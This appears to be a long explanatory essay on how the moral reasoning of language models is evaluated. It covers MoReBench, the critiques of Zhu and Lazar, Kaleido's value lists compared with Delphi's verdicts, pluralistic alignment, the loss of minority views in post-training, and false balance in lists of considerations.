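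Length also affects scores, as it did for Kaleido. The larger Qwen3 model scored highest on final answers, with 77.6 at about 6,000 characters per answer, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 65.5 at about 2,300. The team also publishes scores per 1,000 characters, on which Claude Opus 4.1 gets 28.8 and Qwen3 only 12.9. This adjustment is probably too harsh on long answers. An answer twice as long must earn twice the points to keep the same score, but writers tend to cover the most obvious considerations first.

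A further experiment tested whether the written reasoning affects the decision. In 30 cases, the team replaced a model's thinking trace with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The three models tested then changed their decision 81 to 92 percent of the time. When the expert's argument supported the choice they had already made, they changed it only 1 to 10 percent of the time. The reasoning therefore affects the decision, unlike Kaleido's post-hoc explanations. But the experiment shows only that the models follow a good argument for either side, not that they can weigh the two against each other.

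### Reasoning within a moral theory

*MoReBench* also includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason within a particular moral theory. The prompt names a theory, defines it and asks for a decision based on it. These are the average scores:

| Theory | Its test for an act, roughly | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on this principle? | 65.9 | 77.4 |
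| Act utilitarianism | Does it produce the most well-being overall? | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Do principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it? | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | Would self-interested bargainers agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 | 68.8 |

The paper describes this as partiality towards Kant and utilitarianism. It suggests that these theories are more common in academic writing, or that the differences are a side effect of training. "Partiality" is misleading, though, because the models were told which theory to apply. The scores measure how well they apply each theory, not which one they favour without instructions.

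The differences may also come partly from the rubrics, since one theory's criteria could be harder to meet than another's. In the final answers, the gap between utilitarianism and virtue ethics shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.5. Gauthier's theory still scores lowest, so someone who wants advice from that perspective will probably get a weaker answer.

### Giving models the experts' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* underestimates the models because it gave them and the experts different tasks. The experts listed what a good answer should contain, while the models had to answer a question. Good advice from a friend about a kind lie, for example, doesn't mention every consideration that might matter.

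Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics themselves, following nearly the same instructions as the experts. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether each of the experts' criteria made the same point as something in the model's rubric. The resulting score is the percentage of the experts' criteria that the model captured, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar compared it with the model's ordinary *MoReBench* score on the same 100 scenarios:

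| Model | Experts' criteria captured in its rubric (%) | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models can clearly identify more considerations than they include in their open answers, but it is hard to tell how many more because the test is lenient. The judge looks for the underlying point of each expert criterion anywhere in the model's rubric, which is often long. In one sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, while the experts wrote about 23. Some expert criteria, such as considering the implications of each option, are also so general that almost any rubric would contain them.

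Another comparison in Zhu and Lazar's data is much less favourable. A program that measures how similar two phrases are in meaning found no close match for 46.5 percent of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar warn that this method can fail to match two phrasings of the same concern, so the figure is probably too high. It's also hard to say whether 89 percent is impressive without having a second expert write a rubric for the same scenario and checking how much of the first rubric it captures.

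### What the models added

Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

In one scenario, a music journalist is considering writing a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the expert noted that the other band members may be blameless, and that another journalist might write the article anyway. Only GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist is a lifelong fan and may be biased, and it suggested asking an editor. All of these points seem worth making.

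Much of what the models added is about how to answer the moral question rather than the question itself. Another model, which sorted the points by type, labelled 2,559 of the models' extra points "practical wisdom or framing", which includes advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way or to connect the reasoning to the conclusion. A further 829 concerned uncertainty. Without these two types, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. The models and experts had similar numbers of points on consequences (878 and 917), but the models had more on duties, rights and autonomy (397 and 237).

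Length probably explains part of the remaining difference. GPT-5.4 wrote the longest rubrics of the 11 models and had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the shortest and had the lowest, 1.63 to 1. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points were unique, including its own.

### Rewriting the experts' criteria

The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, and to avoid any that suit only one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public scenarios against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

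Some of the original criteria do look too narrow. In a scenario about someone reluctant to take medication, one criterion required the answer to describe "the bad precedent" of ignoring a therapist's advice. A good answer could easily leave this out. The new version requires only that the answer address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the person's reasons for hesitating.

Unsurprisingly, scores rise when criteria become more general. The models also disagreed about which criteria were too narrow. When Zhu and Lazar had three models apply the rule to a sample of the experts' criteria, only 23.8 percent were rejected by all three. Rewriting only those would presumably have raised the scores less.

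The 56 percent of criteria that kept the experts' original wording are better evidence that the models do well. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored between 84 and 88 on them. These criteria may be easier than average, because the ones left unrewritten were the general ones, but they also best fit the experts' instructions.

### Are the models better than reported, or is listing just easy?

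Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly more capable of moral reasoning than people previously believed. Their results also fit a less flattering explanation, that listing considerations is easy but turning them into a good judgment is hard.

The small models' results support the less flattering explanation. On average, their rubrics captured only about 3 points less than those of the three larger models, but their open answers scored 15 points lower. If a model with 3 billion parameters can list most of what the experts listed, lists don't help much in judging which model reasons better.

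But small models can give good open answers. Two other small models, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, scored 72.4 and 69.7 across all 500 scenarios, against 73.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models get most of their moral knowledge from ordinary text, and that later training shapes which parts of it they use in an answer. If so, the weak open answers may come from this later training, which developers can change fairly easily.

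The *MoReBench* paper also contains a rough human comparison, though Zhu and Lazar write that none exists for this task. Trained philosophers' strong arguments for opposite conclusions scored 53 and 55, while the models' final answers averaged 72, though the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale. If they are, the philosophers' scores show that a person can reason well and still miss almost half of the points, so a low score is weak evidence of bad reasoning. They don't show that the models reason better than philosophers, because the philosophers wrote only about 500 words and had to argue for one conclusion.

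Both explanations are probably partly right. The models can identify most of the relevant considerations, and the original scores understated this. But neither study measures well whether a model gives each consideration the right weight. Zhu and Lazar accept that a rubric like this can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

### Appropriate answers and the reasons behind them

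*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. Performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while competence is the ability to produce them *because of* the morally relevant considerations.

A model may advise against telling a friend a kind lie because it has taken account of the friend's interest in the truth, or because advice columns usually recommend honesty. Its answer and its list of reasons could be the same in both cases, because texts that recommend honesty usually give reasons for it.

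The difference matters when the situation is unusual. If the friend is dying and has asked only for comfort, a model that responds to the relevant considerations should adjust its advice, while one that repeats common advice may not. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence helps predict how a model will behave. A news page from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. Nobody can test such a model on every patient in advance, so it matters whether its good decisions are based on the relevant considerations.

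High scores on *MoReBench* are therefore better evidence of competence than correct verdicts, but they don't prove it. The experiment with replaced thinking traces shows that written reasons can change a decision, but not that a model's own reasons are the morally relevant ones or that the model would have found them without help.

The scenarios make the task much easier because they average 195 words and already state many of the considerations. The Himalayan scenario, for example, mentions four that appear in the rubric: the grant funding, the team's reputation, Alex's symptoms and the possible medical benefits. Kaleido had to work from a phrase like "Biking to work instead of driving". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying too much on scenarios that highlight their moral features in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov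 and Lazar, 2026) adds that most tests check whether models match human judgments on such prepared cases.

Seth Lazar co-wrote both of these sceptical papers as well as the optimistic one with Zhu, and the positions are compatible. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model may do well on these and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. Other studies have found that morally irrelevant details can change a model's judgment. Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests for competence with tests designed to expose its absence. For the kind lie, researchers could change a detail that should affect the advice, such as whether the friend is about to enter her work in a competition, and then one that shouldn't, such as the colour of the work.

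### A distribution over moral theories

A model that lists considerations usually doesn't put a number on any of them. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, propose a different output, which describes each case by three numbers that add up to 1:

α + β + γ = 1

Here α stands for consequentialism (judging acts by their results), β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology (judging acts by duties and rights). The kind lie might get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which would mean that duties matter most in this case but results and character also matter.

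The team assembled 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories, such as Stoic virtue ethics or rule utilitarianism. Most came from online forums. When a theory had too few examples, the team had a DeepSeek model write more. DeepSeek V3 assigned the three numbers to each case, and the team treated these as the true values because DeepSeek V3 agreed with human annotators more closely than the other models the team tried.

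A set of standard machine-learning classifiers then predicted which of the 15 theories each case belonged to, using the text, the three numbers and details such as the person's intention and the severity of the consequences. They were right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 85.6 percent without the three numbers and to 77.8 percent with the text alone. The published accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases. If that was its size, including the three numbers added only three correct answers.

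The 88.9 percent measures how often the system picks the one theory that the team had assigned to a case, not whether its distributions are right. Some cases may be easy to match, because a case that DeepSeek wrote to illustrate Stoicism is likely to contain typically Stoic language.

The spread of the distribution also depends partly on a setting. The classifier's probabilities were initially very spread out across the 15 theories, so Aijaz and colleagues applied a standard adjustment that raises large probabilities and lowers small ones. Their setting would change probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to about 61, 26 and 13. They want to use the spread to detect cases that need human attention, but the number of such cases would change with the setting.

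Even accurate numbers would leave out much of what Kaleido's list contains. A score of 0.5 for deontology doesn't show which duty is involved or whether that duty counts for or against the lie. The lie might be wrong under both deontology and consequentialism, or under only one of them, and the three scores could be the same in either case. Because the scores must add up to 1, a case in which duties and results both matter a great deal can also get the same scores as one in which both matter only a little. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories. In their illustration, the user or the system's builder chooses which theory decides the verdict.

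## Whose moral disagreement survives in a list of values?

Kaleido and the general models can show that reasons conflict, as honesty and kindness do in the case of the kind lie. But the objections about averaging and about whose judgments Delphi reflects concern disagreement between people. A list can represent conflicting reasons well and still represent disagreement between people badly.

### Sixty people and forty people

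Suppose that 100 people judge the kind lie, and that 60 call it wrong and 40 call it fine. A single-verdict model that prints the most common answer gives "it's wrong", and the 40 disappear. A consideration-generating model lists honesty against the lie and kindness in its favour. The 40 can find their reason on that list, which meets a good part of the complaint that majority votes hide minority views. But the list would look the same if opinion were divided quite differently:

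| People who call the lie wrong | Single verdict | List of considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | It's wrong | Honesty opposes, kindness supports |
| 60 of 100 | It's wrong | Honesty opposes, kindness supports |
| 40 of 100 | It's okay | Honesty opposes, kindness supports |

The verdict at least shows which side is larger, so on this one point a reader learns more about the 100 people from the verdict than from the list.

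The missing numbers hardly matter to someone deciding whether to tell the lie, since kindness is as good a reason with 5 supporters as with 40. They matter more to a company that has to choose one policy for all its users.

### One direction for each reason

People can also disagree about whether the same consideration supports or opposes an act. GPT-4 gave each consideration in Kaleido's training data one valence. For "robbing for eating", it wrote that justice opposes the act because robbery violates other people's rights. Someone who thinks a just society wouldn't let people go hungry could say that justice supports the robbery.

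In a similar case, GPT-4 counted justice in favor of Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families. It wrote that the pirates are trying to resolve economic inequality, which they see as a just cause. Sorensen and colleagues showed this claim to annotators, and only 24 percent agreed. Many of the rest may think that justice counts against the pirates.

Averaging has therefore partly shifted from the act to each reason. If 70 of 100 people think justice condemns robbery for food and 30 think justice excuses it, a list that prints "justice opposes" hides the 30, just as Delphi's verdict hides the 40. The label "either" doesn't solve this, because it can mean that the direction depends on unknown facts or that people disagree.

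When Kaleido gives "opposes" a probability of 0.7, that is a forecast of how likely GPT-4 is to write that label. It doesn't mean that 70 people out of 100 would choose it, and there is no strong reason to expect GPT-4's labels to vary from case to case in the same proportions as people's opinions.

Disagreement at this level isn't rare. When crowdworkers checked valence labels from Kaleido and GPT-4, two workers who saw the same label disagreed about whether it was correct in 14 percent of comparisons. Some of the labels came from the smallest and weakest versions of Kaleido, but both workers in each comparison were judging the same label.

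### Using conflict to predict disagreement

Even without counting people, a list might reveal which acts divide them. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with a version of Kaleido that combines the considerations on a list into one set of probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". They measured how evenly these probabilities are spread, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

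With two options at 50 percent each, the entropy is 1 bit. A 60–40 split gives almost as much, 0.97 bits, while a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits because one answer dominates.

The team ran this version of Kaleido on two datasets. MoralChoice has 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. Social Chemistry has norms for which workers estimated what percentage of people would agree. The team counted a norm as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99 percent and controversial if it was below 50 percent. In both datasets, cases with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict either.

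This result is useful because a system could use the entropy as a warning that a single verdict would mislead. But the test compared clear cases with very unclear ones and left out norms in between, so it doesn't show that entropy can distinguish a 60/40 split from an 80/20 split. The Social Chemistry figures are also guesses about public opinion. A norm that only 5 percent of people accept would count as controversial, even though nearly everyone rejects it.

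High entropy can also occur where people agree. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because an injured stranger needs a lift to hospital. Keeping promises counts against the act and helping the stranger counts for it, so the combined output could be evenly split, even though hardly anyone would say she should have kept the promise.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

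*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three aims that the word "pluralism" can cover. A system can show the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), answer from a particular point of view when asked (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a population does (distributional pluralism). Delphi and Kaleido do differently on each:

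| Aim | What it means for the lie | Delphi | Kaleido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range | One reply covers both "wrong" and "fine" | No | Partly: it lists reasons for both |
| Follow a chosen view | A user who puts loyalty first gets an answer from that standpoint | No | Partly: a user can ask how loyalty bears on the lie |
| Match a population | About 60 of 100 replies are "wrong" and 40 are "fine" | Not in its printed answers | No |

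Delphi's training came closer to the third aim than Kaleido's did, because it rewarded accurate forecasts of crowdworkers' judgments.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested general models against the third aim. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments from commenters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each dilemma to make it harder for models to recall the original threads. They then asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared each model's share of "acceptable" answers with the commenters' share.

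The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from people by 25 percentage points on average, and Anthropic's Claude models by about 28. A gap of 25 points could mean that a model calls the lie fine in 65 of 100 replies when only 40 of 100 people do, which would reverse the majority. A mixture of models reduced the gap to 22 points. Giving the models ages and genders typical of the forum's users didn't help.

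The gap between the models' judgments and people's was small when people agreed and grew when they didn't, reaching 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most divided dilemmas. A single-verdict model that always answers "acceptable" would show a similar pattern, because it would be off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree with it and by 50 when opinion is evenly split. The general models did better than that on divided dilemmas, but they often repeated one judgment, usually "acceptable".

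These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Russo and colleagues asked them for verdicts rather than lists of values. A model that gives the same verdict a hundred times may still describe both sides well when asked.

### Losing a view in training

Whether a model can describe both sides may depend on its post-training, the stage in which developers turn a language model into an assistant. They often reward the kinds of answers that people prefer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how this can magnify a small majority. Suppose that every answer calling the lie wrong earns Δ more reward than every answer calling it fine. In the ideal result of such training:

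New odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

The odds are the probability of "wrong" divided by the probability of "fine", and a larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. If the model starts at 60 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "fine", the odds are 1.5. With Δ = 0.5, the probability of "wrong" rises to 71 percent for β = 1, 95 percent for β = 5, and 99.6 percent for β = 10. Delphi's training would have left it at 60 percent, whereas reward training can nearly eliminate the 40 percent probability of "fine".

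Dierking and colleagues used questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first, to test the effects of one-sided training. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side and tested them on new questions. The models soon chose the favoured side almost every time.

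With more training, the models also became worse at adopting the opposing view when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of the two options expressed that view. Matching an option to a view closely resembles Kaleido's valence task, so one-sided training might also damage a model's ability to list considerations for a view it doesn't favour.

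The loss was at least partly reversible. After a little extra training on identifying which option fits which view, the Llama models could follow either side on request for over 90 percent of new questions, up from almost none. They mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt named no side, so a model can have a strong default and still represent other views on request.

The experiment doesn't show how far this happens in deployed models, because the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, while companies combine many goals when they train theirs. The models also kept the ability longer in free-form answers, where some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

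Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to preserve disagreement in a model's default answers. The developer sets a target mix of views, and training penalises the model for departing from it. In early experiments with one Llama model, this brought the mix of answers closer to the target. But the method measures the mix across many questions, so a user who asks once about the lie could still get only one side.

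Lists therefore partly answer the averaging objection. They can show a minority's reasons beside the majority's, which Delphi's verdict can't do, but they don't show how large each group is and can still hide disagreement about an individual reason. A general model can fill some of these gaps if a user asks for the arguments on each side, unless its training has made it less able to present one side's arguments.

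### From crowdworkers to GPT-4

The description of Delphi's crowdworkers as mainly educated white Americans is second-hand. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the workers who labelled the original collections, so they relied on what the earlier papers reported. Delphi's 92.8 percent accuracy is the rate at which workers judged its answers plausible. Jiang and colleagues didn't record those workers' age or gender, so little detail is available about who they were.

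Delphi did learn some norms of other cultures. For example, it labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France but rude in Vietnam. Its mistake about eating with the left hand in India shows that it learned such norms unevenly.

Kaleido's considerations come from GPT-4, which has no age, race or nationality. GPT-4 learned from text by a vast number of people, so it may have picked up moral ideas that few American crowdworkers would mention, but it may also favour the ideas that appear most often in that text. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be limited to the values of certain majority groups.

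To look for such a bias, the researchers recruited 613 people in the United States through CloudResearch, a service that can target demographic groups. They included 168 white, 115 Black, 61 Asian and 34 Hispanic people, and 68 described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer. The participants provided 31,000 annotations on 683 considerations from 100 situations, marking whether they agreed with each consideration and whether a perspective was missing.

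On average, they agreed with 81 percent of the considerations. Personal agreement is a stricter test than the earlier quality check, which didn't require it. Agreement was lowest, at 8 percent, for a claim that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord.

The team compared people by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, men were more likely to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. But the team ran 32 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two would look significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ.

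### Why similar averages don't show equal representation

The study suggests that overall agreement doesn't differ greatly between groups, but it doesn't show that the lists represent every group. Some groups were too small to compare reliably. For instance, only nine participants described their gender as non-binary or other.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the tests compared averages. If liberals reject one fifth of the considerations and conservatives reject a different fifth, both groups agree 80 percent of the time and the averages show no difference. Sorensen and colleagues print some examples that go in opposite directions:

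| Situation | Claim in the list | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | The duty to protect life includes fugitives | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | The weapons could violate civilians' right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | People should earn what they receive | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
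| Hugging someone | There may be a duty to follow social customs | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

The team chose these examples for their unusually wide gaps, which are probably due in part to chance. The examples still show how differences on particular considerations can cancel out in an average.

We also can't learn much about what a list is missing by asking whether people agree with what is on it. Two groups could report missing perspectives equally often but have different ones in mind. Some perspectives people wrote in, such as "do what is correct", didn't fit the format of values, rights and duties.

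The team searched the data for the rights in the Universal Declaration, a standard from outside the United States, and found all but one. But a single match anywhere among 31,000 situations was enough, so a right counted as found could still be missing from the lists where it matters most. The search also covered only rights, so it couldn't detect that the data lacked, say, a duty to one's ancestors.

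### The values that people and models mention

Russo and colleagues compared the reasons that people and general models gave for their judgments. They used Kaleido to extract the values from each explanation and grouped the results into 60 broader values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models mostly used familiar human values but relied on them far more heavily:

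| Value | Share of models' mentions (%) | Share of people's mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3 | 5.5 |
| Care | 12.7 | 3.9 |
| Well-being | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Respect | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Honesty | 4.7 | 3.5 |

When asked about the kind lie, a model with these habits might mention honesty, care and the friend's autonomy but leave out a less common value that matters to a particular reader.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because it was measured with Kaleido. Kaleido learned its vocabulary from GPT-4, so it may sort a language model's tidy prose into a few standard values more easily than Reddit comments. The groups of similar values also overlapped a good deal before five annotators revised them.

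Another measure in the same paper shows a smaller gap. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues calculated the entropy of the values mentioned, scaled so that 1 means an even spread. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Some difference is unsurprising, because the human explanations for each dilemma came from many people, while the repeated answers came from a single model.

Russo and colleagues partly closed the gap by giving a model, before each answer, a sample of the values people tend to mention on that topic. According to the paper, this improved the match with people by 64.3 percent and increased the variety of values by 13.1 percent. But the method needs data from real people, who in this case were commenters on one Reddit forum. A hospital that wanted a model to reflect its patients' values would have to collect data from those patients.

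Lists of values have so far broadened systems' answers more than they have made them representative. Kaleido can mention values that Delphi's crowdworkers might have passed over, and a reader who cares about a missing value can ask about it. But its lists don't identify who holds each value, and this is harder to find out than it was for Delphi because GPT-4 wrote the values in Kaleido's training data. The objection about whose judgments a system reflects therefore applies to Kaleido largely unchanged, and to general models whenever they present their own selection of values as the range of human opinion.

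## Does a list of considerations still tell people what is right?

Talat and colleagues' objection that moral judgments are always normative still applies to Kaleido's lists, even though they don't contain the words "it's wrong". Listing "honesty opposes" for a kind lie also makes a claim about that lie, and someone had to decide which claims of this sort a list should contain.

### Where a list takes sides

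The choice of what to list can itself be controversial. For "Allow cats to kill mice", GPT-4 listed a duty to protect vulnerable beings, which opposes the act. Many people think that nobody owes mice protection from cats, so for them there is no duty here to outweigh. But leaving it out would have favoured their view over that of people who think we owe the mice something.

The relevance filter then removes some candidates. Kaleido has separate cut-offs for values, rights and duties, so a stricter cut-off for duties would weaken the case of anyone who reasons about morality mainly through duties. The developers tuned the cut-offs to match GPT-4's lists, so nobody decided on moral grounds how strict the one for duties should be.

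Whether an item is marked for or against an action can also change the impression a list gives. For "Asking an AI for advice about ethical problems", Kaleido marked wisdom and truth-seeking as in favour, and a duty to consider the AI's biases as "either". Someone could reasonably see those biases as a reason not to ask.

GPT-4's wording sometimes favours one side within a single list. In its list for "robbing for eating", the robber "may believe" in a right to food, but "we have a perfect duty not to steal from others". This makes the reason in favour of the robbery look like one person's opinion and the reason against it look like a fact. Kaleido learned to write explanations from examples like this one.

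Even the order of the considerations involves a choice. Kaleido lists values first, then rights, then duties. Sorensen and colleagues define duties as potentially weighty reasons that competing concerns don't easily override, so a hurried reader may miss the reasons that matter most.

### How much less a list commits to

Still, a line on a list commits a system to far less than a verdict does. The verdict "The lie is wrong" contradicts everyone who would tell the lie, but someone who would tell it can accept the line "Honesty opposes" and reply that her friend's feelings matter more. That line contradicts only those who think honesty doesn't count here at all, as it arguably doesn't when a card player bluffs.

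Medical ethics already has a list of considerations that doesn't settle what to do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* describes a widely used framework of four principles for doctors: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. Because the framework deliberately doesn't rank them, two doctors can agree that holding a psychiatric patient against her will protects her and overrides her wishes, and still disagree about whether to do it.

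This seems right for the kind lie, where almost everyone accepts both reasons. It works less well where people disagree about whether a consideration exists. A list about abortion has to include or omit a fetus's right to life. Many people on both sides think this right settles the matter if it exists, so including it is nearly as controversial as giving a verdict.

Developers could avoid some of this by attributing every consideration to the people who hold it. GPT-4 did this for "Saving my black cat called Pepper", writing that "some people may argue" that animals have a right to life. If every line took this form, a list would be much easier to read as a description of opinion, though the developers would still have to choose whose opinions to include.

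### Turning a list into a verdict

The version of Kaleido that Sorensen and colleagues used to predict disagreement combines the items on a list with this formula:

V(*a*) = Σ R(*v*|*a*) × V(*v*|*a*)

Here *a* is the act and *v* is a consideration on the list. R(*v*|*a*) is the consideration's relevance score, and V(*v*|*a*) is its valence. The system multiplies the two for each consideration and adds up the results.

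For the kind lie, suppose that valence is a single number from −1 (opposes) to +1 (supports). This simplifies the real system, which has separate probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Product | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 | +0.09 |
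| Trust | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.42 | −0.33 |

With only honesty and well-being on the list, the total is slightly positive and the lie counts as acceptable. Adding trust makes the total negative, although the scores for honesty and well-being haven't changed, so the result depends on what the system lists.

Honesty matters between friends largely because it lets them trust each other, so giving trust its own line in the formula may count one concern twice.

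Errors and repetition in a list can change its total. For example, the published list for driving at the maximum speed of the road has one line that supports the act and six that oppose it. If every line has a relevance of 1, and "supports", "opposes" and "either" count as +1, −1 and 0, the total is −5. Removing the three lines that wrongly assume the driver is breaking the law raises it to −2, and then merging the three lines about danger into one raises it to 0.

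The formula also treats relevance as a measure of importance, although Kaleido's model card warns against reading the scores that way. If most of the scores on a list are close to 1, as they were for biking to work, the formula mostly counts the items on each side. It also gives a duty no more weight than a value with the same score, even though the developers write that duties are hard to override.

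Users can see how much each consideration contributes, and they can give a weight of zero to any they want to ignore. Someone who sets honesty to zero in the example gets +0.39, so the lie becomes acceptable again. This lets users see and make the normative choice themselves, but the system can then approve or condemn the same lie depending on what they leave out.

### Agreement with the Norm Bank

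Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on four parts of the Norm Bank. These are the percentages of correct labels:

| System | Social Bias Frames | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido with the formula | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| Kaleido after adjustment | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| Always the most common label | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Delphi | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |

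Delphi's lead is unsurprising, since it had trained on examples from these collections and Kaleido hadn't. Kaleido did much better than the simple baseline on ETHICS and Moral Stories, which have no neutral label. On the other two collections, it barely beat a system that always gives the same answer.

The adjustment is a simple statistical model that converts Kaleido's outputs into labels. It raised accuracy on Social Chemistry by 14.8 points without changing any of the lists. Many of the verdicts therefore depended on where the system drew the lines between good, neutral and bad, and readers can't tell from the considerations where those lines are.

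Developers probably shouldn't try to match Delphi's score on the test. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the majority prejudices that critics objected to in Delphi. The test also accepts only one answer per act, which makes it a poor fit for a system built on value pluralism.

The same answers can come from different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models make decisions for organisations, found that in one domain models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well their decision process fitted the organisation's. Two systems could likewise agree that a kind lie is wrong, one because it harms trust and the other because it breaks a rule.

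Low agreement on ETHICS is more worrying, because that collection avoids controversial cases and its questions should be easy. Kaleido with the formula got more than one in five of the scenarios wrong, which is a poor record whether the errors come from the lists, the formula or both.

### Contrived reasons

A system that looks for reasons on both sides of a question may create false balance by presenting a contrived reason for a side that no reasonable person would take. Critics of news reporting have long made a similar complaint about journalists who give both sides of a settled question equal space. Kaleido seems especially vulnerable to this because GPT-4 was instructed to list every potentially relevant value, including opposing ones.

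Sorensen and colleagues tested whether Kaleido would list opposing considerations even when a case was one-sided. They wrote 20 situations for which they couldn't think of any reasonable consideration on the other side. Ten were clearly bad, such as genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten were clearly good, such as making a friend smile. They ran Kaleido on all 20 after they had finished developing it, and it listed nothing in favour of the bad acts and nothing against the good ones.

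The researchers fairly call this "limited evidence", since a system that invented a reason in one out of ten such cases would have about a 12 percent chance of passing all 20. The wording also makes the test easier. Six of the ten bad acts include a phrase that rules out most excuses, as in "Killing someone without cause" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason". Some of the good acts are similarly qualified, as in "Give to those in need if you can afford to".

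The 20 cases include genocide, but not genocide with an excuse like "if it creates jobs", which had led Delphi to call genocide okay. The test therefore left out the kind of question most likely to make Kaleido generate a contrived reason.

Kaleido's lists are less reassuring in ordinary cases. The paper includes ten chosen at random. One counts compassion and gratitude in favour of "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away". Another includes a "duty to express displeasure" in support of honking ten times at a driver who cut in. GPT-4 also wrote some strange considerations for the training data. For "Killing a potato to save a frog", it suggested that choosing which being lives could show a lack of respect for nature, and only 24 percent of annotators agreed.

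These examples are mostly harmless, and ten lists are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But they show that Kaleido can pass the test with extreme cases and still give contrived reasons in other cases.

### Deciding which reasons are reasonable

To exclude contrived reasons, the system has to judge which reasons are reasonable, and that is a normative judgment. Listing them misleads people, because a reason in favour of genocide, printed in the same format as the reasons against it, would suggest that the question is open.

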